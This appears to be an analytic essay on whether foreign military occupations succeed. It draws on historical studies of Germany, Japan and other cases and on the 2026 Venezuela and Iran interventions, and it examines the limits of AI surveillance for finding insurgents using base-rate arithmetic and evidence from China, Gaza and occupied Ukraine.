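The occupations also damaged America's reputation. The share of Germans with a favourable view of the United States fell from 78 per cent around 2000 to about 30 per cent in 2007, according to the Pew Research Center, then rose to 64 per cent in 2009, after Obama took office. Opinion in Turkey, where the Iraq war was extremely unpopular, barely recovered. Some of the damage lasted into early 2022, when several European governments doubted American warnings that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, partly because they remembered that the United States had been wrong about Iraq's weapons.

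Yet the United States kept its allies. Brooks and colleagues cite several analyses that found no sign of other major powers forming alliances or building up their forces to balance against the United States, even under Bush. Finland joined NATO less than two years after the fall of Kabul, and Sweden followed in 2024. Both feared Russia and evidently still valued an American promise to defend them. Predictions of American decline continue, and The American Conservative now calls retrenchment inevitable because of the Iran war.

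The wars probably did little harm to American primacy, mainly because the United States had no strong rival when it began them. Defense Priorities' *Grand strategy* (2025) adds that the lack of a rival explains why the United States did not try harder. No other great power was there to stop it from invading Afghanistan and Iraq, and no outside danger forced it to spend what its ambitions there would have required. If the United States occupied a large country today, it would have to keep much of its army there while facing China as a rival, which would put it far closer to the position of the overstretched powers in Kennedy's book.

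## Have other occupiers succeeded where the United States failed?

Three weeks before the invasion of Iraq, President Bush told an audience in Washington that many people had once wrongly thought Germany and Japan incapable of sustaining democratic values. The United States had occupied both countries in 1945, met almost no armed resistance and ended up with two of its closest allies. If competent occupations normally turn out like that, the United States failed in Iraq and Afghanistan because it ran them badly, but better planning might have changed little if Germany and Japan were exceptions.

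### Twenty-four occupations

In *Occupational Hazards*, the political scientist David Edelstein (2004) tried to identify every military occupation since the Napoleonic Wars. From a standard list of wars, he counted cases in which one state took control of another's territory but intended from the start to hand it back. This rule excludes colonies, annexed land, and Germany's rule over France in the Second World War, which Germany did not intend to end. He also omitted United Nations missions and brief interventions such as Panama in 1989, which left 24 occupations with a known result. He did not score Iraq and Afghanistan because those occupations were still under way.

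He called an occupation a success if it protected the occupier's interests long after it ended, and if those gains justified the cost. By this test, seven occupations succeeded, four had mixed results and 13 failed. Six of the seven successes began between 1943 and 1945. The other was the allied occupation of France after Napoleon's defeat.

Edelstein judges results from the occupier's point of view. He counts the Soviet occupation of North Korea as a success because the country stayed in the communist camp, and American rule in the Philippines as a failure because it was long and costly and helped to make an enemy of Japan. He admits these judgements are subjective but thinks changing a few would not alter the overall pattern.

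He argues that an occupation needs years to achieve anything, but the longer it lasts, the more local people resent it and the more voters at home want it to end. Occupations therefore tend to succeed where something makes both sides patient. Local people may need help rebuilding after a war, or trust the occupier's promise to leave. The most important condition is that both sides fear the same outside enemy, which gives the occupier a reason to stay and local people a reason to accept it.

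| Threat to the occupied country | Success | Mixed | Failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An outside enemy that both sides feared | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Hostile groups inside the country | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Neither | 1 | 2 | 8 |

John McCloy, who ran the American occupation of West Germany from 1949, noticed this effect as he travelled. In Berlin, which Soviet forces surrounded, the Americans "could do no wrong". In the rest of their zone, where the Soviet army was further away, Germans were more willing to criticise them.

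Promises to leave are harder to make credible. Britain occupied Egypt in 1882 and by one count announced nearly 120 times over the next 25 years that it intended to go. It left in 1954. A fixed deadline is more credible, but it encourages opponents to wait, as Obama's withdrawal date for the Afghan surge did. Edelstein prefers handing over power in stages to people who cooperate, as the Allies did while moving north through Italy. He rated the promises of 12 occupiers as not credible, and none of those occupiers succeeded.

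The table makes the evidence look stronger than it is. All seven cases with a shared enemy date from the end of the Second World War, so something else about those years could explain their outcomes just as well. The Soviet threat can explain why the Japanese tolerated the last years of the occupation, but it came too late to explain why nobody shot at the Americans in 1945. Japanese leftists and liberals widely saw the Americans as liberators until 1947, before the Cold War dominated the occupation, and acceptance then fell as American policy turned against communism.

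Austria is a fairer comparison, because the same people came out of the same war under different occupiers. Edelstein counts the American, British and French zones as a success and the Soviet zone as a failure. People in the Soviet zone feared the army that occupied them.

Excluding colonies also affects the answer, because colonial powers often ruled for generations. Around 1900 Britain could govern nearly 300 million Indians with perhaps 70,000 British soldiers, about one for every 4,000 people, because Indians filled most of the army and nearly all the lower ranks of the administration. Foreign rule can last a long time if enough local people work for it. But nationalism made such people much harder to find in the twentieth century, and by the 1970s the European empires were almost entirely gone.

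In 2004 Edelstein expected the occupation of Iraq to fail because the worst threats to Iraqis came from other Iraqis. Later events broadly fit his theory. The Iraqi government asked American troops to return when the Islamic State was approaching, and parliament voted to expel them in January 2020, after the group had lost its territory. Edelstein's later book expanded the set to 26 cases and found the same dilemma, according to the Cato Institute's *Occupational Hazards*.

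### Where imposed democracy survives

An occupier can secure its own interests without leaving a democracy behind, so how often occupiers do leave one is a separate question. *Forced to Be Free?* (Monten and Downes, 2013) examined 70 twentieth-century cases in which one state removed another's government by force. On average, the countries became no more democratic than similar countries that had kept their governments. It made no difference whether the intervening state was itself a democracy.

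Occupiers did worst when they removed a leader and left his institutions in place. Organising elections and writing constitutions helped, but only in countries that were already fairly rich, had few ethnic divisions and had governed themselves through elected bodies before. West Germany and Japan were industrial countries with little ethnic diversity, and both had held competitive elections in the 1920s. Afghanistan had none of these advantages. International Security's *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, a summary of the research, calls it a paradox that weak and poor states are the easiest to overthrow and the least likely to become democracies afterwards.

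Peceny (2014), in *Article Review 26*, thinks that their choice of cases may have hidden some successes. They count only interventions that removed a leader, which excludes El Salvador in the 1980s, where the United States pressed an allied government to hold freer elections, and Bosnia, where outsiders imposed a settlement. He also points out that efforts to build democratic institutions are associated with more democracy in their full data. The link weakens when they compare each country only with similar ones, and chance alone could produce a link that strong up to one time in ten. The narrower comparison is better because interveners do not choose their targets at random, but this result leaves open whether institution-building helps a little everywhere.

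South Korea suggests that the conditions can also develop later. It was poor when the American occupation ended in 1948, and it spent most of the next four decades under authoritarian rule. By the time it became a democracy in 1987, it had industrialised under an American security guarantee. That took about twice as long as the Afghan war, even though the fighting in Korea had stopped in 1953.

### Why did nobody fight in Germany and Japan?

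In November 1945 the United States had 386,000 troops in Japan, a country of about 72 million people, according to *The Afghanistan Experience* (Goldstein 2012). That was 5.4 troops per 1,000 inhabitants, hardly more than the ratio of foreign troops in Afghanistan at the height of the surge. By the middle of 1946 it had fallen to about 2 per 1,000, a tenth of the ratio that American planners later adopted, and this was enough because nobody was fighting the occupation troops.

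Cora Sol Goldstein, a political scientist, attributes this to the war that came before. The Allies demanded unconditional surrender and deliberately bombed civilians to get it. By her figures, more than five million German and two million Japanese soldiers died, and air raids killed about 600,000 German and 400,000 Japanese civilians. Millions more lost their homes. The survivors were too exhausted to organise a resistance, and they depended on the occupier for food. The Americans also flew 462 heavy bombers over Tokyo Bay on the day Japan signed the surrender, to remind the Japanese who had won.

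In Afghanistan the Americans tried to spare civilians, and Goldstein estimates that their operations in 2001 killed about 0.014 per cent of the population. Most Afghans did not experience the war as a defeat. The Taliban kept their connections in the villages and remained a plausible alternative government, so people who disliked the new order could turn to them. Goldstein concludes that a small war should not be followed by an attempt to remake the country.

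Afghanistan's history is the best objection to this argument. Goldstein herself notes that the Soviet war of the 1980s killed more than a million Afghans and drove over five million abroad. The dead were about 7 per cent of a population of around 14 million, close to Germany's share in the Second World War. Afghans kept fighting anyway, and the Soviet army left. Iraqis in 2003 had also been through three decades of war, repression and sanctions. Suffering does not by itself make people obey, particularly if they have weapons and can retreat to a neighbouring country, which the Germans and Japanese could not do.

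How the fighting ended seems at least as important. On 15 August 1945 the Japanese emperor announced the surrender by radio, and more than three million soldiers overseas laid down their arms, most of them undefeated in the field. General Douglas MacArthur, who ran the occupation, kept the emperor on his throne as a symbol and governed through the existing ministries, partly because so few Americans could speak Japanese. Japanese officials demobilised the army under American orders. Japan also paid about twice as much towards its occupation as it received in American aid, which made a long stay easier for American voters to accept.

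Germany was less orderly. Its national government disappeared, and the Americans ruled their zone directly. But town halls and many local offices soon reopened, with clerks who knew the work, under mayors whom the Americans had picked. The soldiers who might have started an insurgency were in captivity, since the Allies had taken 11 million prisoners. (Most Iraqi soldiers in 2003 had simply gone home.)

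The Americans purged former Nazis in Germany on a large scale without causing an uprising. By June 1946 they had removed 373,762 people from their positions in a zone of about 17 million. That is around 2 per cent of the population, several times the share that lost their jobs under the highest estimate for Iraq's ban on Baathists. The ban alone therefore cannot explain the uprising in Iraq. The Americans did abandon the policy in Germany within a few years, once they wanted a strong West Germany against the Soviet Union, and many of the dismissed officials got their jobs back.

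Germans also obeyed the occupiers long before they agreed with them. In September 1946, 55 per cent of those polled in the American zone said that National Socialism had been a good idea badly carried out. People who held this view could not act on it, because the occupiers banned Nazi parties and symbols, controlled the press and dismissed more than four-fifths of the teachers. The West German state gained legitimacy later, with the prosperity of the 1950s. The Afghan republic never had a comparable period to earn legitimacy, because its opponents were armed from the start.

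### What ruthless occupiers have achieved

Some conquerors extracted a great deal from people who hated them. In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman studied foreign rule over industrial countries, including Nazi Germany's over western Europe, Japan's over Korea and Manchuria, and the Soviet Union's over eastern Europe. He found that a ruthless conqueror could take a large part of their output for years. This contradicted a common view at the time, that modern economies were not worth conquering because skilled workers would not work under threat of force. By later estimates, France handed over to Germany more than a third of what it produced in 1941 and 1942, and about half in 1943.

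The features that made modern economies rich also made them vulnerable to occupiers. They produced much more than people needed to survive, and an occupier could take the surplus by controlling the small number of banks, railways and large firms it passed through. Workers who lived in cities on wages and ration cards could not refuse to work for long, and the state already had files on everyone. In 1942 Germany had only about 3,000 of its own police in occupied France, because some 100,000 French police did most of the policing.

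By Liberman's reasoning, Afghanistan was a poor prospect for any conqueror. It had few factories or banks to seize, and officials can't force farmers who grow their own food to obey by withholding rations. Taking a country's goods also falls short of full political control. Germany ruled France for four years, during a larger war, and resistance was growing when the Allied armies arrived.

Jacqueline Hazelton's *Bullets Not Ballots* (2021) examines campaigns against insurgents that governments won with the help of a Western power, including those in Malaya, Greece, the Philippines and the Dhofar region of Oman. Hazelton found that these governments mostly bought off rival elites with money, posts or a share of power, and used force to control civilians so that insurgents got no food or recruits. In Malaya, the British moved about half a million people, mostly ethnic Chinese, into guarded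 villages. The usual explanation for these victories is that reforms won people over, but the reforms came late or went no further than the elites would tolerate.

Hazelton's cases show what winning governments did, but not how often the same methods fail. The Americans tried similar methods with the Anbar tribes and with Afghan strongmen such as Abdul Raziq, and neither arrangement lasted. The methods seem to need a local government that is strong enough to keep its bargains and willing to do so.

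One limit on American power in both wars was the refusal to use mass violence. The United States could have destroyed towns that sheltered insurgents, expelled their inhabitants or shot hostages, as earlier occupiers had done. Its forces killed many civilians and tortured some prisoners, but its government never adopted extermination or collective punishment as a policy. The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, written with the German occupations in mind, forbids reprisals against civilians, collective punishment and forced deportation. Most Americans would also, rightly, have thought such methods wrong even if the law had allowed them. But an account of what military dominance can achieve must also consider occupiers willing to use these methods.

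An occupier willing to harm civilians on a large scale might sometimes win. Between 1900 and 1902 Britain defeated Boer guerrillas in South Africa by burning farms and interning their families in camps, where about 28,000 Boers died, most of them children. Britain also interned tens of thousands of black Africans, at least 14,000 of whom died. The guerrillas came from a small population and had no refuge abroad.

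Other occupiers used brutality on a larger scale, but it did not make people obey. Germany and the Soviet Union both set out to murder Poland's educated class so that nobody could lead a resistance. Poles still built one of the largest underground armies in Europe, and there were two risings in Warsaw, in the ghetto in 1943 and across the city in 1944. Germany crushed both, the second after two months, so terror kept the city under German control but did not stop people from rebelling. Soviet brutality in Afghanistan also ended in defeat. Germany had the most success in places like France, where it used less violence and a local government cooperated.

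### Who makes the losers comply?

An enemy is made up of many people, and somebody has to get each of them to accept the result of a war. A victor can do this in three ways, which differ mainly in who enforces that acceptance.

| Way of enforcing a victory | What the victor needs | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Destroy the enemy's ability to fight | Readiness to do it again when the enemy recovers | Al-Qaeda's Afghan camps, 2001 |
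| Rule through the enemy's surviving government | Leaders who will cooperate and whom people still obey | Japan, 1945; France, 1940; Egypt, 1882 |
| Build a new government | Police, money, local recruits and many years | Western Germany, 1945; Afghanistan, 2001; Iraq, 2003 |

A victor can destroy the enemy's forces without cooperation, but this leaves the causes of the war in place. That may be good enough if the war is easy to repeat. Ruling through the surviving government takes the least work, because its officials already know whom to tax and its police know whom to watch. But the victor then has to protect the leadership it has just defeated, including its authority over its own people, as MacArthur understood about Japan's emperor.

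An occupier that builds a new government has to win people over or force them to comply one district at a time, with no central authority that can surrender on their behalf. The United States did this in both Iraq and Afghanistan, partly by choice, since it dissolved the Iraqi army and rejected a deal with the Taliban's leaders in 2001. A new government did succeed in western Germany, but the Americans began there with a disarmed population and an industrial economy.

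### Venezuela and Iran in 2026

In 2026 the United States tried to dictate who governed two countries without occupying either. Neil Melvin, an analyst at the British defence institute RUSI, called this a "low-cost model of regime change" in *From Iran to Venezuela, Trump toys with 'in-and-out' military options* (2026). He contrasted it with the troops, aid and nation-building that had tied down earlier administrations.

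On 3 January American special forces seized Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, in a raid and flew him to the United States to face drug charges, but left his government in place. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president, and Washington began to give her instructions. *Venezuela's Post-Maduro Political Transition And U.S. Policy* (Seelke, 2026) describes an American plan for stabilisation, then economic recovery and reconciliation, then a political transition. The Trump administration has secured economic deals and a military agreement, and it can use sanctions if Rodríguez does not keep her commitments. A *New Yorker* profile quoted in The Rio Times' *Venezuela's Leader Leaves Her Candidacy Open* (2026) reports that "everyone knows" the Americans in Caracas "are running the country".

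Before the raid, Downes and O'Rourke had warned that removing Maduro would be very difficult and that such operations were usually followed by chaos and violence. The raid removed him in one night, and by November there had been no civil war. A likely reason there was no war is that the same ministers, generals and police were still in charge.

That is also why the transition is in doubt. María Corina Machado, the opposition leader, returned from exile on 25 October and wants an election in 2027, which polls suggest she would win easily. Two days later the State Department published a timetable. According to Diario Las Américas' *Transición política en Venezuela es parte de un acuerdo bipartidista en EEUU* (2026), it called for a new supreme court by mid-December and then a new electoral council. Rodríguez would then declare the presidency vacant, starting a six-month countdown to a vote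 in about July. Rodríguez answered that Venezuelans would make such decisions in Venezuela, and by 2 November the department's statement had disappeared from its X account. On 9 November the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, repeated the steps but gave no election date, as La Estrella de Panamá's *Marco Rubio habla sobre el cronograma para llamar elecciones en Venezuela* reported. Rodríguez said she didn't know whether she would stand.

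Rodríguez can give Washington oil contracts with little risk to her rule, but a free election would probably end it. Monten and Downes would expect this difficulty from an intervention that removes a leader and keeps his institutions. It resembles the American problem with Karzai and Maliki, except that the United States has far less invested in Rodríguez and can threaten her more credibly.

The attempt in Iran went much worse. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February, and Israel killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. Phenomenal World's *The Venezuela Illusion* (2026) notes that Trump promised to topple the Islamic Republic, while his defence secretary spoke of destroying its nuclear programme, missiles and navy. Trump told Iranians to take over their government once the bombing stopped. According to Jackson's *An Unlearned Lesson* (2026), the regime was still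 in power by mid-July and had made no major concessions on its nuclear programme. In August it still controlled the Strait of Hormuz.

Bombing could destroy Iranian weapons, which is the least demanding of the three ways to enforce a victory and the most likely to need repeating. But the surviving government refused to do what the United States wanted, and nobody was on the ground to replace it. Unarmed Iranian civilians were supposed to do that against a security force that had lost its leader but was still armed.

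Galen Jackson compares the war with five earlier attempts at regime change in the Middle East: the Suez crisis of 1956, Israel's invasion of Lebanon in 1982, the long American effort to remove Saddam Hussein, the overthrow of Muammar Gaddafi in Libya in 2011, and the American-backed coup in Iran in 1953. He finds that in all of them, leaders wrongly assumed that military strength would produce the political result they wanted, and that removing the ruler would either bring in someone more moderate or cripple the state.

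He chose these cases because they illustrate the errors, so they cannot show how often such operations fail. He also acknowledges that the 1953 coup gave Washington a friendly government for about 25 years. In remarks to CNN, reproduced by Defense Priorities, Downes cites the same coup as a warning about Venezuela, because the revolution that ended the Shah's rule in 1979 left the United States with an enemy for almost half a century. The raid on Caracas counts against the second misjudgement Jackson identifies, since removing one man there produced a more compliant government. It worked because Maduro's deputies, unlike Khamenei's successors in Tehran, were willing to deal, which the Americans could not have ensured by force.

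## Could AI surveillance identify the people who resist?

Maduro's deputies had offices and telephone numbers, so the Americans knew whom to threaten. An occupier that cannot get a country's leaders to control insurgents has to find the insurgents one at a time. American soldiers struggled to do this in Iraq and Afghanistan because the people who knew the insurgents would not name them. AI would change such a war most directly if it could identify insurgents without informants.

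In *Wars of None*, Meserole (2018) set out how AI surveillance might identify people who resist. He started from *Small Wars, Big Data*, by Eli Berman, Joseph Felter and Jacob Shapiro, which treats insurgency as a contest over information. An army can encourage civilians to share information by building clinics and protecting villages, or it can use violence to make them talk. Meserole, then at the Brookings Institution, thought cheaper surveillance might allow a "big brother" approach that bypasses civilians. With enough cameras, sensors and computing power, the army could recognise and follow everyone, and would have little need for informers.

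Meserole described two possible futures. In one, AI works best at large scale under central control, so a government with American or Chinese technology could unravel insurgent networks so quickly that it seldom had to fight. In the other, AI is cheap and easy to copy, so insurgents have weapons nearly as good as the government's. The Islamic State was already flying shop-bought drones in Iraq and Syria, and free software could help such drones recognise targets. Meserole expected both futures to happen at once, with AI strengthening insurgents in weak or failing states and making it harder for them to operate everywhere else. This forecast is hard to apply to an occupation, because the army of a very strong state is operating inside a very weak one.

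Even if an occupying army could recognise and follow everyone, it would still have to work out who was planting the bombs. An occupier may want to find a person whose name and face it already has, predict which strangers will take up arms, or learn what the whole population thinks. Software can be good at one of these tasks and poor at the others.

### How many of the people flagged would be insurgents?

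Suppose that 2,000 of the 1,000,000 adults in a city are insurgents. A system examines everyone's phone records and movements, and it is right 99 per cent of the time, both about insurgents and about everyone else. It flags 1,980 of the insurgents. It also flags 1 per cent of the 998,000 other people, which is 9,980. The share of flagged people who are insurgents is

1,980 / (1,980 + 9,980) ≈ 17 per cent.

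About five in six of the people on the list are innocent, because innocent people outnumber insurgents by 499 to one.

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) use a more extreme case, with ten real threats among a million people. A system that is 99 per cent accurate would flag about ten thousand innocent people to catch those ten. They conclude that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. But better software can reduce the error rate, and insurgents in a war are usually much more common than one in 100,000.

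*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) includes a fictional scene in which a man posts angry rants online and buys materials for a protest. The person who comes to arrest him says, "You can't argue with 99.9% accuracy." If the system in the city were right 99.9 per cent of the time, it would flag 1,998 insurgents and 998 other people, so a third of the people it flagged would not be insurgents.

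A second test helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. Suppose it is also 99 per cent accurate and is used only on the people already flagged. It flags 1,960 of the 1,980 insurgents but only about 100 of the 9,980 innocent people, so about 95 per cent of the people flagged by both tests are insurgents. The next table shows what happens if the second test tends to flag the same innocent people as the first.

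| Share of the wrongly flagged people whom the second test also flags | Insurgents left on the list | Innocent people left on the list | Share who are insurgents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% (independent) | 1,960 | 100 | 95% |
| 10% | 1,960 | 998 | 66% |
| 25% | 1,960 | 2,495 | 44% |
| 50% | 1,960 | 4,990 | 28% |

Independence is hard to get because the same facts about a person's life affect every kind of data. An insurgent's brother may share his house and car and phone him every day. A taxi driver goes wherever his passengers go, and some of them may be insurgents. A system that analyzes calls and one that analyzes movements will both tend to flag these two men.

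Slides that *The Intercept* published in 2015 show that the American National Security Agency searched Pakistani phone records for people who travelled and made calls like al-Qaeda couriers. The people it flagged included Ahmad Zaidan, who ran Al Jazeera's office in Islamabad and had interviewed bin Laden. The slides labelled him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. A reporter who covers militants has to travel to them and arrange meetings, much as a courier does.

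An army also has no good way to check whether its system is 99 per cent accurate, because that would require a reliable list of insurgents, which is what it is trying to produce. It could use past arrests instead, but software trained on the raids that Afghan strongmen instigated would learn to flag more of the strongmen's rivals.

People also change their behaviour once they know what the system is looking for. Anastasopoulos and Lian mention masks, coded language and phones left at home. Protesters in Hong Kong shone laser pointers at cameras and, according to the German Marshall Fund's *On Facial Recognition, the U.S. Isn’t China—Yet*, cut down lamp posts that might have concealed cameras. Such changes make a model trained on earlier behaviour less accurate, but they also make it harder for insurgents to operate. Bin Laden had no telephone or internet connection at his last house, so he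 had to run al-Qaeda through couriers, and the CIA found him by following one of them.

Wrongful arrests can produce new insurgents. If the army arrests everyone on the first list, it catches 1,980 insurgents and 9,980 innocent people. If one in five of those wrongful arrests drives the prisoner or a relative to join the insurgency, the army has replaced everyone it caught. After a second, fully independent test, each wrongful arrest would have to produce about twenty recruits to replace the insurgents caught. Better accuracy could therefore make the same policy shrink an insurgency instead of enlarging it.

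The army does not have to arrest everyone on the list. If one name in six belongs to an insurgent, a person on the list is about 80 times as likely to be an insurgent as a randomly chosen adult. A city with a million adults would have at least 20,000 soldiers and police at a ratio of 20 per 1,000 people, and they could discreetly question 12,000 people over some months. But this requires the large force and the conversations with local people that surveillance was supposed to make unnecessary.

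### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best statistical evidence that AI helps a government control people comes from Chinese protests. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) identified local police purchases of facial recognition among almost three million government contracts and matched them with 9,267 reports of unrest between 2014 and 2020. Police bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest, so the places with the most AI also had the most unrest, which makes the technology's effect hard to measure.

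To get round this problem, they used 18 measures of weather, such as rain, thunder and wind, to work out which conditions went with unrest on days when people were also protesting elsewhere in China. The same weather produced less unrest in prefectures (the level of government below a province) whose police already had more facial recognition. A prefecture one standard deviation above average in police AI had about a quarter less unrest from such weather than an average one. Where police had bought many cameras as well, the reduction was about half. Cameras without the software had no effect, nor did AI bought by bodies outside the police, such as banks, hospitals and schools.

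The result is only suggestive. In two of the four versions of the main test, chance would produce an effect that large 5 to 10 percent of the time. Although the weather is random, police chose whether to buy AI, and the prefectures that bought it may also have tightened control in other ways. Beraja and colleagues checked for some of these, including police hiring, and the result held. They say they do not think China's stability rests mainly on AI. The data also record purchases, and ChinaFile warns that what Chinese officials buy is a poor guide to what they install or how well they use it.

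*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper presented in August 2026, reached a similar conclusion from different data. It used software to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were densest. Without facial recognition, cameras were associated with fewer protests only within about 200 metres, and some protests seem to have moved a few streets away. These findings are correlations, but both studies suggest that cameras do little unless software can identify the people they record.

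Facial recognition can identify protesters in China because the state already has their names and photographs. One contract in *AI-tocracy* required a system covering at least 30 million people in a single province, more than 25 times as many as American forces enrolled in Afghanistan. Protesters also have to gather in public, usually near a camera, while an insurgent can plant a bomb on an unlit road. So the Chinese evidence shows AI can help a well-organised state find known people in places it already controls. It is much weaker evidence that AI would help foreigners in a country where they have no reliable register of the population and do not control the roads at night.

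Russian police used facial recognition in the same way to identify Nikolay Glukhin after he held a one-man protest on the Moscow metro in 2019. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that this had violated his right to privacy.

Even China's surveillance system did not prevent the November 2022 demonstrations against Covid lockdowns. The Record's *China’s tech weapons roll in to quell demonstrations, identify protesters* describes them as the largest since 1989 and credits phone tracking and facial recognition with helping to end them. The streets were mostly quiet within about a week, before the government dropped most of the restrictions on 7 December, which suggests that the police response worked. But the police had also filled the protest sites with large numbers of officers, and the protesters soon got the policy change they wanted.

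### Xinjiang's police and camps

China's government has come closest to Meserole's big brother in Xinjiang, the north-western region where most Uyghurs live. In March 2014, attackers whom the government linked to the region stabbed 31 people to death at a railway station in Kunming. Two months later, bombers killed 39 people at a market in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital. The authorities responded with a monitoring system. It combined biometric records, phone tracking and automated risk scores for each person, according to PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*.

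Chinese officials say there have been no terrorist attacks in Xinjiang since the end of 2016. Outsiders cannot check this fully, but the violence does seem to have mostly stopped. It is very hard to say how much the software contributed, because the government also used methods that could crush an insurgency without any computers. Adrian Zenz and James Leibold found that Xinjiang had advertised roughly 90,000 security jobs in about a year from August 2016, or nearly four for every 1,000 residents, in addition to its existing police. The government sent more than a million officials to stay regularly with local families, where they could see who prayed and who avoided alcohol. And it held perhaps a million or more people in camps, most of them Uyghurs, out of a Uyghur population of about 11 million.

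According to a leaked police bulletin published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in 2019, the software named 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to camps and put 706 in criminal detention. Even by Chinese police standards, the evidence apparently justified a criminal charge against fewer than 3 per cent of the people flagged. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police's phone app in 2019 and found that using an unusual amount of electricity or avoiding one's neighbours could count as suspicious.

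A government that doesn't mind locking up innocent people can use a very inaccurate test. The false alarms in the worked example would be a serious problem for an occupier that wanted Afghans or Iraqis to support the government it had installed. In Xinjiang, false alarms mostly meant more prisoners. Indiscriminate violence of this kind can backfire, as Kalyvas argued, but Uyghurs had no rival side to join. They had no armed refuge within reach, and the authorities had taken their passports.

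The Chinese police are still trying to improve their predictions. AsiaNews' *Beijing is testing algorithms to 'prevent' social unrest* describes a patent from a police academy in Fujian for software that would detect crowds and rising tension from microphones, cameras and official reports. Other recent proposals treat long unemployment, or staying at home for more than a week, as signs of danger. Outsiders don't know how many of these systems will be used. Even with its cameras, China still pays "grid workers" to watch a few streets each and report on the residents, and several of the systems depend on them.

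### Why did Israel not see the attack coming?

Israel watched Gaza for years with drones, balloons, cameras, ground sensors and phone intercepts. Yet on 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Islamist movement that ruled the territory, sent thousands of men across the border. They killed about 1,200 people and took some 250 hostages. An article in The Conversation soon afterwards blamed failures of human intelligence and Hamas's success in hiding its preparations.

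It later emerged that Israel had much of the information about Hamas's October 2023 attack in advance, but its officers could not tell that this time Hamas meant to act. In November 2023 Ronen Bergman and Adam Goldman reported in the *New York Times* that Israeli intelligence had obtained the plan more than a year before the attack. An analyst warned in July 2023 that a Hamas exercise closely followed the plan, but a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary. The army's own inquiry, published in February 2025, found that commanders had believed Hamas wanted calm and could not mount a large invasion.

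Better software might have helped a little, for instance by pointing out that the exercise matched the plan. But it would have had very few cases to learn from. Hamas had never done anything like this before, and many of its exercises had led to nothing. The officers would still have had to believe the warning. Israel also had no troops stationed inside Gaza after 2005, so the attack is weaker evidence about places that an army patrols every day.

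In the war that followed, Israel used AI to choose targets. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 men in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources, Israeli intelligence officers, said that checks had found Lavender wrong about 10 per cent of the time, and that soldiers often approved a target in about 20 seconds. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify terrorists, and called the system a database for cross-checking intelligence.

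If the 10 per cent figure is right, the list was far more accurate than the one in the worked example, partly because of the size of Hamas. With around 30,000 fighters among perhaps 1.1 million adults, even the 99 per cent accurate test would produce a list on which almost three-quarters of the names were correct. But the figure also implies that Lavender marked some 3,700 men by mistake. The figure itself was a judgement by the people who ran the system, made in secret and during a war.

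Finding so many fighters did not defeat Hamas. In January 2025 Antony Blinken, the American secretary of state, said Hamas had recruited almost as many new militants as it had lost. By then Israeli bombing had killed tens of thousands of people and destroyed much of Gaza, so wrongly listing people as fighters explains only a small part of that recruitment.

Israel has kept expanding its intelligence collection. In 2025 *The Guardian* reported that Israel's signals intelligence unit had been storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls, and separately that the unit was training a language model on intercepted Arabic conversations. Recording calls in bulk was already possible, but no army had enough linguists to listen to them all. A model that can understand Arabic or Pashto would remove that bottleneck, which may be more useful to an occupier than any other change since the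 American occupations. There is no public evidence yet of how well the Israeli model works.

### Screening people in occupied Ukraine

Russia's rule over occupied Ukraine is a closer parallel to the American wars than a Chinese city is, because a foreign army took the territory by force and some residents are helping the other side. Unlike the United States in Iraq and Afghanistan, Russia claims the land as its own, so this is annexation. Since 2022 the Russians have put residents through a process they call filtration. Soldiers and security officers photograph people, take their fingerprints, search their phones and question them about relatives in the Ukrainian army. By August 2022, researchers at Yale had identified 21 sites used for filtration in and around Donetsk province.

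Russia has also made people register themselves. Residents without Russian passports have found it increasingly hard to get medical care, pensions or work. In March 2025 President Vladimir Putin ordered Ukrainian citizens without legal status in Russia to obtain it or leave by 10 September. If people need something from the state, an occupier can use such pressure to build, with little effort, the records that American soldiers tried to collect by hand.

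These measures have not stopped the resistance. In October 2024 a car bomb killed the head of security at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which the Russians had occupied since the first weeks of the invasion. That December another killed a former prison chief in Donetsk, a city that Russia and its allies had held for ten years. Ukrainian intelligence probably helped with many such attacks. But attacks have been far rarer than in Iraq, which had hundreds a week, and residents have mostly resisted by sabotage or by reporting Russian positions to the Ukrainian army.

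Other factors explain this better than AI does. Many of the people most likely to fight had fled, others could join a regular army on the far side of the front, and the Russians have relied heavily on informers and torture. By May 2023 the UN human rights office had documented 864 cases in which Russia had arbitrarily detained people, most of them civilians. Over 90 per cent of the released civilian detainees it interviewed described torture or other ill-treatment. The publicly known methods of filtration are mainly checkpoints, databases and phone searches. Their use supports the view that registers help an occupier find people it already suspects, but provides little evidence about whether an occupier can predict who will resist.

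### What frightened people do not say

An occupier also needs to know what people think, including those who will never use violence. In 2018 the historian Yuval Harari argued that AI would suit dictators because it could process all the information a central government gathers. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, replied that such governments find it very hard to get good information in the first place, and that software cannot fix this because the cause is political. People who may be punished for complaining stop complaining, so the ruler no longer knows how angry they are.

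The political scientist Eddie Yang tested a version of this argument. According to Farrell, Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and applied a model that a Chinese company used to score how politically sensitive posts were. Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* reports that the more repression there was, the less accurately AI censored, and that it did especially badly in political crises. People who censor themselves leave few examples of forbidden opinions for a model to learn from, and in a crisis they suddenly write things that were rare in its training data.

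Adding more posts from the same network barely helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where China's censors had no control, improved accuracy significantly. This approach has limits, because the coded language people use on Chinese networks may not appear on foreign ones (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

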